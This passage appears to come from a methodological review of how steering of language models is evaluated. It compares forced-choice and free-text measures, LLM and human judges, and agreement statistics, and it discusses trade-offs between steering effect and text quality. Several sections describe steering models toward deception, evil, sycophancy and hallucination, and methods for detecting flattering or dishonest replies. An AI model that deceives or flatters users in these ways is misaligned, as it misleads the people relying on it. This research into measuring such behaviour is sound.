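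Steering can work in free text for at least some properties. Braun and colleagues steered 13 models, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They built their vectors from 100 pairs of contrasting texts and tested on 250 articles in most settings. Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries. For news summaries by the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.08 without steering, 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. A prompt asking for a positive emphasis gave 0.27.

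Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was strong enough to damage the text, probably because of the models' safety training. When steered for sentiment, the models sometimes invented good or bad events to fit the requested tone. A multiple-choice question about sentiment would not reveal this, because the model can only choose from the given answers.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, covered a wider range, with 50 behaviours and 1,000 test prompts for each. They built each vector from 200 examples, applied it at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 0 to 100. They compared the results with simply telling the same model which role to play:

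| Kind of behaviour | Trait score with steering | Trait score with prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can strengthen a general tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. This is plausible, though they tested steering on only one model and at one layer. The trait scores also don't measure the quality of the replies. Steered replies averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance, compared with about 88 and 80 for prompting, so the trait often appeared in poor answers. The judge may also have rewarded caricatures, as Bas and Novak point out.

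The vectors didn't predict which behaviours would steer well. The size of the difference between positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with the trait score (−0.045). *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists predicting steerability from a description of the behaviour as a long-term aim, so for now researchers have to test each behaviour.

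Neither Braun et al. nor Bas and Novak included a multiple-choice test, so their results can't show whether letter scores would have predicted the same successes and failures. The older comparison by Panickssery et al. is more useful for that question because it used the same model, vectors, layer and strength for both formats.

### When a forced-choice score is enough

A forced-choice score is enough when the claim is about a choice between fixed answers. If a company uses a model only to label reviews as positive or negative, the probability of each label is the behaviour to measure. A forced-choice score is also enough for a patching study of where a model settles on one of two options. Researchers should still report the results for each answer order, the share of questions on which the score moved the wrong way, and the two answers' combined probability.

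Letter scores are also useful for searching through layers before running a test that takes more compute. But they shouldn't be used to reject a vector, since adding the myopia vector had no effect on letters but a large effect on replies.

For a claim about what a model writes, the researcher needs to check that multiple-choice scores and free text agree. The check uses the same questions, vector and strength in both formats, with several sampled replies per question, and tests whether the questions with the largest effects on letter scores also have the largest changes in their replies. The judge that scores the replies needs its own check. If the two formats agree on a few hundred questions, letter scores can reasonably stand in for free text on similar questions with that model. The researcher needs to repeat the check for a new model, a much higher strength, or a new kind of task, such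 as one where the model pursues a goal over many steps instead of answering a question.

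## Judging free text: classifiers, language models and people

Trained classifiers, prompted language models and people all make mistakes when they judge free text. Even a fairly accurate judge can lead a steering study to the wrong conclusion if the judge makes more mistakes on steered text than on unsteered text.

### Cost, consistency and typical errors

A trained classifier sorts text into fixed categories learned from labelled examples. A prompted language model can quickly score anything the researcher can describe. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used 1.2 million scores from GPT-4o to choose a vector for a study of warm and friendly AI in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*.

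Human raters cost much more. Diallo and colleagues paid each participant £7.50 to rate 48 texts, which took 65 minutes on average. At about 16p per text, 1.2 million scores would cost around £190,000.

| | Trained classifier | Prompted language model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Very low | Low | High |
| Consistency | Same score every time | Fairly steady, until the model or the instructions change | Varies a lot between individuals |
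| Typical errors | Forces text into the categories it knows | Misses subtle cases, misreads damaged text | Interpret the scale differently, let one impression colour another |

A language model may also be a poor judge of its own writing. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that in steering research the same model often generates and grades the outputs. Diallo and colleagues used the same model in both roles when measuring comprehensibility, though they also asked people. Using a judge from another model family, as *Genesis Steering* (2026) does, is an easy precaution.

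### Writing the instructions

Suppose a vector is meant to make a model admit when it doesn't know an answer, and a judge has to decide whether the model does so in each reply.

The researcher first chooses between labels and a scale. A yes-or-no label is the easiest to check, but it has no category for broken text. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses three labels: understeered, successfully steered and oversteered. In one example, a model is asked what machine learning is while being steered with a vector for adding emojis. A sentence with an emoji counts as successfully steered, and a row of emojis counts as oversteered.

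Scales give more detail, but their middle points tend to be unreliable. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), people agreed with 55% of the judge's fluency scores of 3 out of 5, but with at least 78% of its scores at the extremes.

The rubric then has to settle borderline cases, such as whether "It was probably 1947, but check" counts as admitting ignorance, or whether a reply counts if it says "I'm not sure" and then states a wrong answer with complete confidence. It's best to find such cases in replies that won't be part of the final test, and to write the decisions down.

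The judge should also see the user's question and, if it has to decide whether the model really lacked the answer, the correct answer. Some studies also show the judge the unsteered reply, because comparing two texts is often easier than scoring one. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), three people compared 200 steered outputs with their unsteered versions and decided whether the steered one showed a reasoning strategy more explicitly. A language model judge agreed with them 82% of the time. Such a comparison shows which text has more of the behaviour, but not how often the behaviour occurs.

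The judge shouldn't know which replies came from the steered model. For a language model judge, this means leaving the condition out of the prompt and randomising the order of any pair. Human judges should also see the replies from all conditions shuffled together. Blinding is never perfect, because judges can often tell that badly damaged text came from the steered model.

Scoring also needs an explicit rule for broken text. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards emotions and had GPT-4o label the emotion in each open-ended reply. Adding a vector to every layer at high strength produced the target emotion in 92.4% of replies, against 87.3% for their best prompting method. But the steered replies averaged only 2.4 out of 5 for fluency, while the prompted ones averaged 4.6.

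Banayeeanzade and colleagues therefore excluded any method with an average fluency below 4. This catches the worst cases, but a method can have an acceptable average even if a minority of its replies are broken. It seems safer to have the judge mark each reply as readable or broken, and to count the broken ones as failures.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

Researchers check a judge by comparing its labels with people's labels on the same replies. Sensitivity is the share the judge labels correctly among replies that show the behaviour, and specificity is the share it labels correctly among replies that don't.

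The most common summary is simply how often the judge and the people agree, and it can be very misleading when one label is rare. Here are two invented checks of a judge that looks for deception, each on 200 replies:

| | Deception is rare | Deception is common |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that people labelled deceptive | 10 | 100 |
| Deceptive replies the judge caught | 2 | 92 |
| Honest replies the judge labelled deceptive | 8 | 8 |
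| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Sensitivity | 20% | 92% |
| Specificity | 96% | 92% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

The judge in the first column misses eight of the ten deceptive replies but still agrees with people 92% of the time. A judge that labelled every reply "honest" would agree with them 95% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance:

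$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the chance agreement, which depends on how often the judge and the people use each label. In the first column both say "deceptive" 5% of the time, so

$$p_e = 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.95 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.16$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

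Kappa, by contrast, can make a decent judge look bad. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which checks summaries of court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 for a rating on which the two sides agreed exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. Nearly all the ratings fell in one category, so chance agreement was already very high. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found the same with coding agents, where its judge had a kappa of 0.85 for one kind of violation and about zero for two others that hardly ever occurred.

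This is awkward for steering studies in particular, because steering is supposed to change how common the behaviour is. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half of the replies show the behaviour, but only 0.43 if 5% do. A researcher who compared kappa before and after steering could easily conclude that the judge had become more accurate, when only the mix of replies had changed.

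*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends choosing judges by Youden's *J* instead, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 and doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps kappa but also reports raw agreement. For a steering study, sensitivity and specificity themselves are the most useful numbers, because a researcher can use them to correct the result for the judge's errors.

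Figures for agreement between a judge and people should be given separately for each label. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three judges on replies to users with signs of psychosis. The judges' overall kappas with a panel of people ranged from 0.56 to 0.75, but their kappas on single criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

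### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Let $\theta$ be the true share of replies with the behaviour, $q_1$ the judge's sensitivity and $q_0$ its specificity. The share that the judge labels "yes" consists of correct detections and false alarms:

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language model judges. The formula's denominator is Youden's *J*.

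Return to the vector for admitting ignorance. The judge finds admissions in 18% of unsteered replies and 42% of steered ones. If it has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity throughout, the true shares are 10% and 40%, so the raw gain of 24 points is an underestimate. But steered text may well be harder to judge. Perhaps the vector makes the model ramble, and the judge takes some of the rambling for admissions. If specificity falls to 70% on steered text, the result is very different:

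| Condition | Judge's figure | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Steered, judge equally accurate | 42% | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Steered, more false alarms | 42% | 90% | 70% | 20% |

The gain is now 10 points instead of 30. The same drop in specificity could also produce an apparent effect when steering has no real one. If steering left the true share at 10%, the judge's figure would still double from 18% to 36%.

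The correction has a cost in precision, because the researcher has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of hand-labelled replies. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected figure:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of replies the judge labels, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of hand-labelled replies without and with the behaviour.

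Suppose the judge labels 500 replies per condition, and people label 100 of each kind per condition. In the version with more false alarms, the 95% intervals are about 20% ± 14 points for the steered model and 10% ± 8 points for the unsteered one. The gain is 10 ± 16 points, so we can't tell whether the vector works.

Most of the uncertainty in the steered figure comes from the specificity term. Raising $m_0$ from 100 to 400 would narrow the figure's interval to about ± 10 points, while more examples of real admissions would barely help. Lee and colleagues suggest hand-labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten replies of each kind, and using it to decide where further labels would help most.

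#### When one correction doesn't fit both conditions

Measuring the judge's accuracy once and using it for both conditions saves time on hand-labelling, but steering may change the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works when the behaviour becomes more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where a judge reversed the ranking of two models, though these were different models rather than steered and unsteered versions of one. On biology questions from a standard knowledge test, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw labels made it look 12.7 points less accurate. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates increased this apparent deficit to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval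 far from zero. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

Separate corrections for each model removed the confident mistake, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. Another method did better. It starts from the average of the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine that average, so a poor judge does less harm. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true value.

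These judges were unusually bad at biology, and most steering studies probably have better ones. The maths results from the same study are in a way more worrying, because the judges were decent at maths and their accuracy didn't differ clearly between the models. The true difference was 0.3 points, but the shared correction still put it at −8.9 with one judge and −5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

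Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each model, with intervals, and the difference in *J* between models. If the difference is large, researchers should weaken the claim, not pick the correction that gives the most favourable result. In a steering study, conditions take the place of models, and each steering strength in the final comparison counts as a separate condition.

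### Checking the judge on steered text

Published steering studies usually check their judges, but few checks are detailed enough to use in these formulas. A common one comes from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Five people each scored 30 steered outputs from six methods, all on one layer of one model. The correlation was 0.57 between people and 0.58 between the judge and people. Yang and colleagues cite these figures to support their own judge, which uses nearly the same instructions. These correlations show that the AxBench judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but not that it was equally accurate for all six methods or would be for other models.

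*MetaSteer* ran a smaller check, in which one postgraduate student scored 50 outputs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* has a better design. Three people labelled 600 steered outputs, 100 from each combination of model and steering method, and the judge's labels agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.83. Sampling every combination can show whether the judge fails on one of them, but only if the study reports results for each combination.

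*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) samples by the judge's labels, so that each label appears often enough. This is a good way to find rare errors, and the paper helpfully gives its results per label. But to calculate sensitivity and specificity from such a sample, a researcher needs to weight each label group by its size in the full set. Take 1,000 unsteered replies from the example above. The judge labels 180 of them "yes", 90 correctly, and 820 "no", 10 incorrectly. Without weighting, a sample of 100 replies from each group would make sensitivity look like 98% and specificity like 66%, when both are 90%.

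People can also defer to the judge if they see its answer first. In *Steering Without Breaking*, two of the researchers marked whether they agreed with each of the judge's labels. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), the annotator saw the judge's description of each effect beside the text and confirmed 90% of the effects. This is hard to avoid when the judge writes open-ended descriptions, but when it assigns simple labels, people should label the text before they see the judge's label.

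*Steering Without Breaking* shows why a single agreement figure isn't enough. People accepted 99% of the judge's "formal" labels but only 55% of its "informal" ones. If a vector made text more informal, much of its apparent success would therefore come from the judge's least reliable label.

Agreement between several language models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They used a language model to rate traits from 0 to 100 and checked its judgements against people's. *PERSONA* (2026) compared three judge models from different companies on text steered with such vectors, and all three gave higher trait scores as the steering strength rose. The trend is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one judge, but the three models could share a weakness, such as giving high scores to caricatures.

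### Dishonesty that a judge misses

Low sensitivity is a particular risk when the behaviour is subtle. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) tried to help judges by giving them a second answer for comparison. Their method, JUSSA, uses a steering vector to make the tested model answer the same prompt more honestly. The judge then sees both answers, but only the score for the original answer counts.

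They asked a small Gemma model to comment on 300 short poems. One version of the prompt asked it to answer objectively, and the other said "I really like the poem", which tends to draw out flattery. GPT-4.1-nano then scored each comment for sycophancy from 1 to 10. The table shows how often the comment written for the poem's fan got the higher score:

| What the judge saw | Higher | Same | Lower |
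|---|---|---|---|
| One comment at a time | 42.3% | 57.0% | 1.0% |
| One comment and its steered alternative | 76.7% | 20.7% | 2.7% |
| Both original comments together | 88.7% | 0.0% | 11.3% |

The judge that scored one comment at a time almost never got the order wrong, but it gave most pairs the same score. A study that relied on it could therefore miss a real change in sycophancy. The steered alternative broke most of those ties.

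However, it also raised the scores of the objective comments. If a researcher counted every comment above some fixed score as sycophantic, more harmless ones might be included, and specificity would fall as sensitivity rose. The "right" order also comes from the prompts, since no one labelled each comment by hand, and some of the fan's comments may not have been more flattering. GPT-4.1-nano was a small model even in 2025, so a stronger judge might need less help.

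When this method is used to evaluate steering with, for example, an honesty vector, the alternatives shouldn't come from the same vector. The judge would then be comparing steered text with more steered text, and would probably score it as honest because the two look alike. Checking the output against information the model demonstrably has doesn't require a judge, and is often a better way to measure honesty.

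### What people notice and where they are unreliable

In Diallo and colleagues' study of emotional steering, people and a classifier scored the same texts. People rated each text for six emotions on a scale from 0 to 7. Steering towards anger raised their average anger rating from 0.91 to 3.10, and also raised their ratings for disgust and sadness. The classifier's anger score rose only from about 0.05 to 0.2, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to above 0.5. A researcher using only the classifier would have concluded that the anger vector barely worked.

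Part of the reason is that the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so it can't score a text as both very angry and very disgusted, whereas people could give both a 6. The classifier's scores for disgust and fear also came close to the maximum at high steering strengths, where people's average ratings never passed 5.

Diallo and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.776 between people and the classifier. Their abstract describes this as agreement on text quality, but they calculated it for emotional intensity, using the average rating at each of eight steering strengths. A high correlation means that the two sets of averages rise together, but the classifier could still be wrong about many individual texts.

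Single raters were not very reliable. The intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the texts rather than the raters. For five of the emotions, it was between 0.24 and 0.43 for one rater and between 0.71 and 0.87 for the average of ten. For surprise, it was only 0.05 for one rater and 0.28 for the average of ten, perhaps because steering hardly changed surprise and so the texts differed little in it.

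So one annotator's judgement is weak evidence about something like emotional tone. Relying on one annotator is less of a problem when the question is clear. In *Many Are My Names*, two annotators only had to say whether a described effect was present, and they agreed on 93% of samples.

People are also better at judging whether a change is visible at all. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) had people choose between steered and unsteered answers. They picked the steered answer for 33% of the target questions with the paper's own method and for 15% with a simpler one. This supports the paper's ranking of the two methods, but even with the better one, people didn't prefer the steered answer on two thirds of the questions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found something similar when five of them made 200 paired comparisons each. Their choices broadly matched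 GPT-4o's but showed smaller gaps between methods.

Human judgements can serve as a standard without anyone reading steered text. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 46 round objects, such as oranges and balls, for which people had judged which of two objects was more like a third in either size or kind. The researchers steered models towards size or kind, gave them the same task and compared the resulting maps of similarity with people's. Prompting gave more correct answers than the activation methods on both dimensions, but its maps were closer to people's only for kind. A model can therefore choose the right object more often without organising the objects more as people do, so a claim about human-like behaviour also requires comparing the maps.

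Human raters can also report behaviour that the model doesn't show. Kirk and colleagues steered a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to be more or less "relationship-seeking", which covers warmth, humour and claims of personal experience. In a first test, 297 people rated conversations at different steering strengths. The model seemed warmer to them as the strength rose, with no significant trend in coherence. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up for four weeks of conversations, some with a version that had no memory of earlier sessions. Among people who used that version, those with a warm model rated it 13.2 points higher out of 100 for seeming to remember them than those with a cold one. If memory had been the target behaviour, the ratings would have wrongly suggested that steering worked, an error anyone could have caught quickly by checking the chat logs.

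The results also depended on when people gave their ratings. After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between the two at any point.

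## Weighing the target effect against damage to the model

Even a perfect score for the target behaviour doesn't measure what else steering did to the model. Studies that score only the target tend to favour steering strengths that ruin the text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens in two Gemma 2 models. With every method tested, stronger steering made the replies less relevant to the user's request. In later layers, it also made the target concept more prominent over almost the whole range of strengths. A researcher who chose the strength there by the concept score alone would have ended up near the top of the range, where the replies were least relevant.

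Suppose a researcher tests two vectors for formality at three strengths, and a judge scores both the formality and the quality of the text from 0 to 100:

| Strength | Vector A: formality / quality | Vector B: formality / quality |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 / 95 | 20 / 95 |
| Medium | 60 / 85 | 50 / 85 |
| High | 70 / 60 | 90 / 70 |

On formality alone, B wins by 90 to 70. Researchers commonly take quality into account in three ways. They can combine formality and quality into one score, such as a harmonic mean, and B still wins by 79 to 70. They can set a minimum quality and compare the best formality above it. With a minimum of 85, A wins by 60 to 50, but with a minimum of 70, B wins by 90 to 60. Or they can plot the full curve of formality against quality, which shows that A is better for someone who needs very clean text and B for someone who can accept some damage.

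### AxBench's combined score

AxBench is the best-known example of a combined score. It has 500 target concepts, such as "references to accountability and consequences for actions", and the steered model has to work each concept into its answers to ten ordinary instructions. GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (*C*), how relevant it is to the instruction (*R*) and how fluent it is (*F*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

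$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. An ordinary average would give 1.67 for those ratings and 1.33 for ratings of 2, 2 and 0, so gibberish that mentions the right topic would lose little.

The formula can produce only five values for a single answer: 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2. When the other two ratings are 2, raising the third from 0 to 1 adds 1.5 points, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.5. The score therefore mostly measures how often a method gets at least 1 on all three ratings.

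The harmonic mean can give the same score to methods that behave very differently. A method rated 1, 1, 1 on every answer averages 1. So does a method that alternates between 2, 2, 2 and 0, 2, 2, though half of its answers are perfect and the other half are good answers without the concept. Most users would probably prefer the second method, since it never writes bad text. The tie disappears if a researcher first averages each rating across answers, because the second method then has 1, 2 and 2, which gives a harmonic mean of 1.5. Yang and colleagues, who reuse the score, calculate it for each answer and then average. Any paper that reports a harmonic mean should specify which order it used.

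An answer without the concept scores 0 however good it is, so a vector that does nothing can also score about the same as one that destroys the text. Unsteered models don't score exactly 0, because concepts sometimes turn up by chance. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) used a different judge on 50 of the concepts and got scores of 0.15 to 0.17 for three unsteered models.

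Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each steering method, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. These are the averages over two layers:

| Method | Kind | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (trained edits to activations) | Fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | Fine-tuning | 0.68 | not tested |
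| LoRA (a small set of added weights) | Fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | Steering | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | Steering | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Steering | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Probe direction | Steering | 0.09 | 0.10 |

(LoReFT also changes activations, but the paper groups it with fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts.)

Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning and then steering. But prompting and LoReFT scored almost the same on the smaller model, so prompting's lead comes almost entirely from the larger one. The mean difference, the standard way to build a steering vector, scored at most a third as high as prompting. The probe scored so low that it may have been no better than leaving the model unchanged.

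The low score for sparse autoencoders may be due more to how the researchers picked the features than to the features themselves. The concepts came from automatically generated labels, and Wu and colleagues partly blamed the low score on the quality of those labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled the features with supervision and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score.

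Steering has since overtaken prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* introduced A-PSR, which learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations and applies the result at every layer. It scored 0.87 on the smaller model and 1.12 on the larger one, against 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting on the same subsets. The improvement came from a higher concept rating, and relevance fell noticeably on the smaller model.

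Yang and colleagues later measured these two ratings separately on 50 concepts. On the smaller model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48, while prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11. Someone who cares more about relevant answers than about the concept could reasonably choose prompting, but they couldn't see this trade-off from a harmonic mean alone.

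### Setting a minimum quality

Setting a minimum quality score keeps quality separate from the target score, but the researcher has to choose the minimum. For emotions and personality traits, Xenos and colleagues report the strongest effect among the steering strengths at which fluency and relevance to the prompt both score at least 85 out of 100. They acknowledge that 85 isn't special, so they repeated the selection with minimums from 50 to 90.

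Their own method is contrastive covariance steering (CCS), which removes from a vector the directions that other concepts share. The table shows the average gain over the unsteered model on the five personality traits, across three models:

| Method | Minimum 50 | Minimum 75 | Minimum 85 | Minimum 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | +37% | +33% | +29% | +17% |
| Linear-AcT (adjusts several layers) | +26% | +24% | +24% | +25% |
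| Principal components | +28% | +23% | +20% | +14% |
| Contrastive activation addition | +24% | +22% | +18% | +18% |

CCS leads up to 85 and drops to third at 90. For emotions, it led at every minimum.

Part of the drop comes from missing results. With a minimum of 90, Linear-AcT had no acceptable strength for one of the five traits on Gemma, so its average covers only the other four, while the CCS average covers all five. A method can therefore raise its average by failing completely on its worst trait. It seems fairer to count such a trait as zero gain, so that a method that gains 40% on four traits and fails on the fifth would average 32% rather than 40%.

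They ran a similar test on AxBench, keeping only the concepts on which every method met the minimum. CCS stayed first, but its lead over the next method shrank from 206 percentage points with no minimum to 4 points with a minimum of 1.6 out of 2, which left only 11 of the 50 concepts. Only the first and last places stayed the same throughout the paper's table, although the paper describes the order of the methods as unchanged. For instance, the principal-component method overtook Linear-AcT at 1.6.

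A minimum also depends more on the judge than a ranking does. When 23 people rated 296 AxBench answers, they ranked the methods in the same order as the language model judge, but the judge was stricter about fluency. A minimum of 1.6 from that judge may therefore exclude text that people would consider fine.

In a test of longer conversations, Xenos and colleagues applied the minimum to each reply instead of to an average, and counted the share of replies that got at least 1 out of 2 for both concept and fluency. They steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns:

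| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 36% | 10% |

The model steered with contrastive activation addition eventually began to repeat itself. A test of single replies would have shown CCS and the system prompt as about equally good and missed the decline in all three methods.

#### Three pass marks in a row

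Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turned this idea into three pass-or-fail tests, which check whether steering produces the target behaviour, whether the model keeps its accuracy on general benchmarks, and whether the effect survives changes to the prompt. All three use multiple-choice questions. The paper gives full results for refusal, with four models and two methods (contrastive activation addition and inference-time intervention). All eight combinations failed the test for the target behaviour.

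The second test distinguished the two methods better than the target score did. On three of the four models, their probabilities for the refusing answer were within 0.01 of each other. But contrastive activation addition passed the general-accuracy test on all four models, while inference-time intervention failed it on all four.

The other verdicts are harder to interpret. To pass the first test, a method has to reach a set level, improve enough on the unsteered model and work consistently across questions. Inference-time intervention raised Gemma-7B's refusal rate from 32% to 74% and still failed this test. Readers who saw only the verdict could easily think it had done nothing.

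The robustness test has a bigger problem. It divides the probability of the target answer on altered prompts by the probability on normal ones, and uses the worst ratio. In all eight cases, the worst ratio came from prompts in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits. The probabilities on those prompts were all between 0.46 and 0.51, about what guessing between two answers would give. Perhaps these models, which have 7 to 13 billion parameters, couldn't read the prompts.

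If every method falls to chance, the ratio is highest for whichever had the weakest effect to begin with. Only contrastive activation addition on Gemma-7B passed, and it had the lowest probability on normal prompts of all eight combinations. Its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, keeping 83%. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the same method fell from 0.77 to 0.51, keeping 66%. The unsteered model's score on the Base64 prompts would have shown whether steering contributed to this result.

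Ding and colleagues also chose each method's strength by its target score alone, and only then tested for damage. At a slightly lower strength, inference-time intervention might have kept most of its effect and passed the accuracy test. They acknowledge that testing each method at a single strength can't show the whole trade-off.

### Comparing methods at the same coherence

Researchers can remove some of this arbitrariness by comparing methods at equal coherence. *Steer Like the LLM* does this for three traits (evil, sycophantic and hallucinating) at two coherence levels, 80 out of 100 and the level that ordinary prompting reaches on the same model.

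| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: at 80 / at prompting's level | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 46.1 / 28.9 | 49.8 / 30.2 | 74.8 / 34.8 |
| S-PSR, one layer | 91.1 / 66.8 | 98.8 / 74.7 | 83.3 / 60.9 |
| A-PSR, all layers | 98.6 / 92.5 | 99.2 / 96.4 | 96.8 / 83.9 |
| Prompting | – / 91.5 | – / 95.7 | – / 71.6 |

Prompting has no strength to adjust, so it has a score at only one level of coherence. S-PSR, the version that steers one layer, beats prompting on two of the three models when its score is taken at a coherence of 80, but this comparison is unfair because S-PSR's text is then less coherent than prompting's. At equal coherence, S-PSR loses to prompting on all three models, by 11 to 25 points. A-PSR still beats prompting at equal coherence, though by only about one point on the two Llama models.

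The coherence level at which steering methods are compared can also change their ranking. On Qwen, the mean difference scored higher than a fixed vector trained to imitate prompting when coherence was 80 (74.8 against 71.6), but much lower when coherence matched that of prompting (34.8 against 48.8).

Two methods with the same average coherence can differ in how many unreadable replies they produce, so it helps to also report the share of replies that score below a low coherence threshold.

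### The full curve and SteerScope

Researchers can avoid choosing a level by running each method at many strengths and plotting the full curve of target effect against damage. One method dominates another if it has a stronger effect and does less damage. If the curves cross, neither method is better overall, and the choice depends on how much damage the user will accept.

Yang and colleagues built SteerScope (October 2026) around such curves. They compared 23 methods, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on the same two Gemma 2 models as AxBench. SteerScope has 15 metrics. One is AxBench's concept rating, and three concern how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. The other 11 measure side effects:

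- relevance and fluency, rated as in AxBench
- accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge), SuperGLUE (language understanding) and easy maths problems
- the share of prompts on which the model follows precise instructions, which a program can check
- TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions
- two measures of social bias from BBQ
- how often the model complies with harmful requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones

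To put the damage on one axis, they divide the loss on each metric by the metric's range and average the results:

$$D = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{loss}_j}{\text{range}_j}$$

A *D* of 0.10 means that the 11 metrics got worse by an average of 10% of their range.

A-PSR beat prompting on the AxBench score here too. At the strength that gave its best AxBench score, it raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with a *D* of 0.11 and 0.12 respectively. But no steering method, at any strength, expressed the concept more than prompting did while causing less damage. Once the wider side effects are counted, A-PSR expresses the concept more strongly than prompting but also does more damage to the model.

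Prompting didn't dominate A-PSR either, because it expressed the concept less strongly. A user who wants the strongest possible effect may still prefer A-PSR, and steering lets them adjust the strength gradually.

AxBench doesn't measure most of this damage. Going by the separate test on 50 concepts, A-PSR's losses in relevance and fluency on the smaller model contribute only about 0.025 to *D*, so roughly three quarters of the 0.11 must come from the nine metrics that AxBench doesn't include.

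#### Does the result depend on equal weights?

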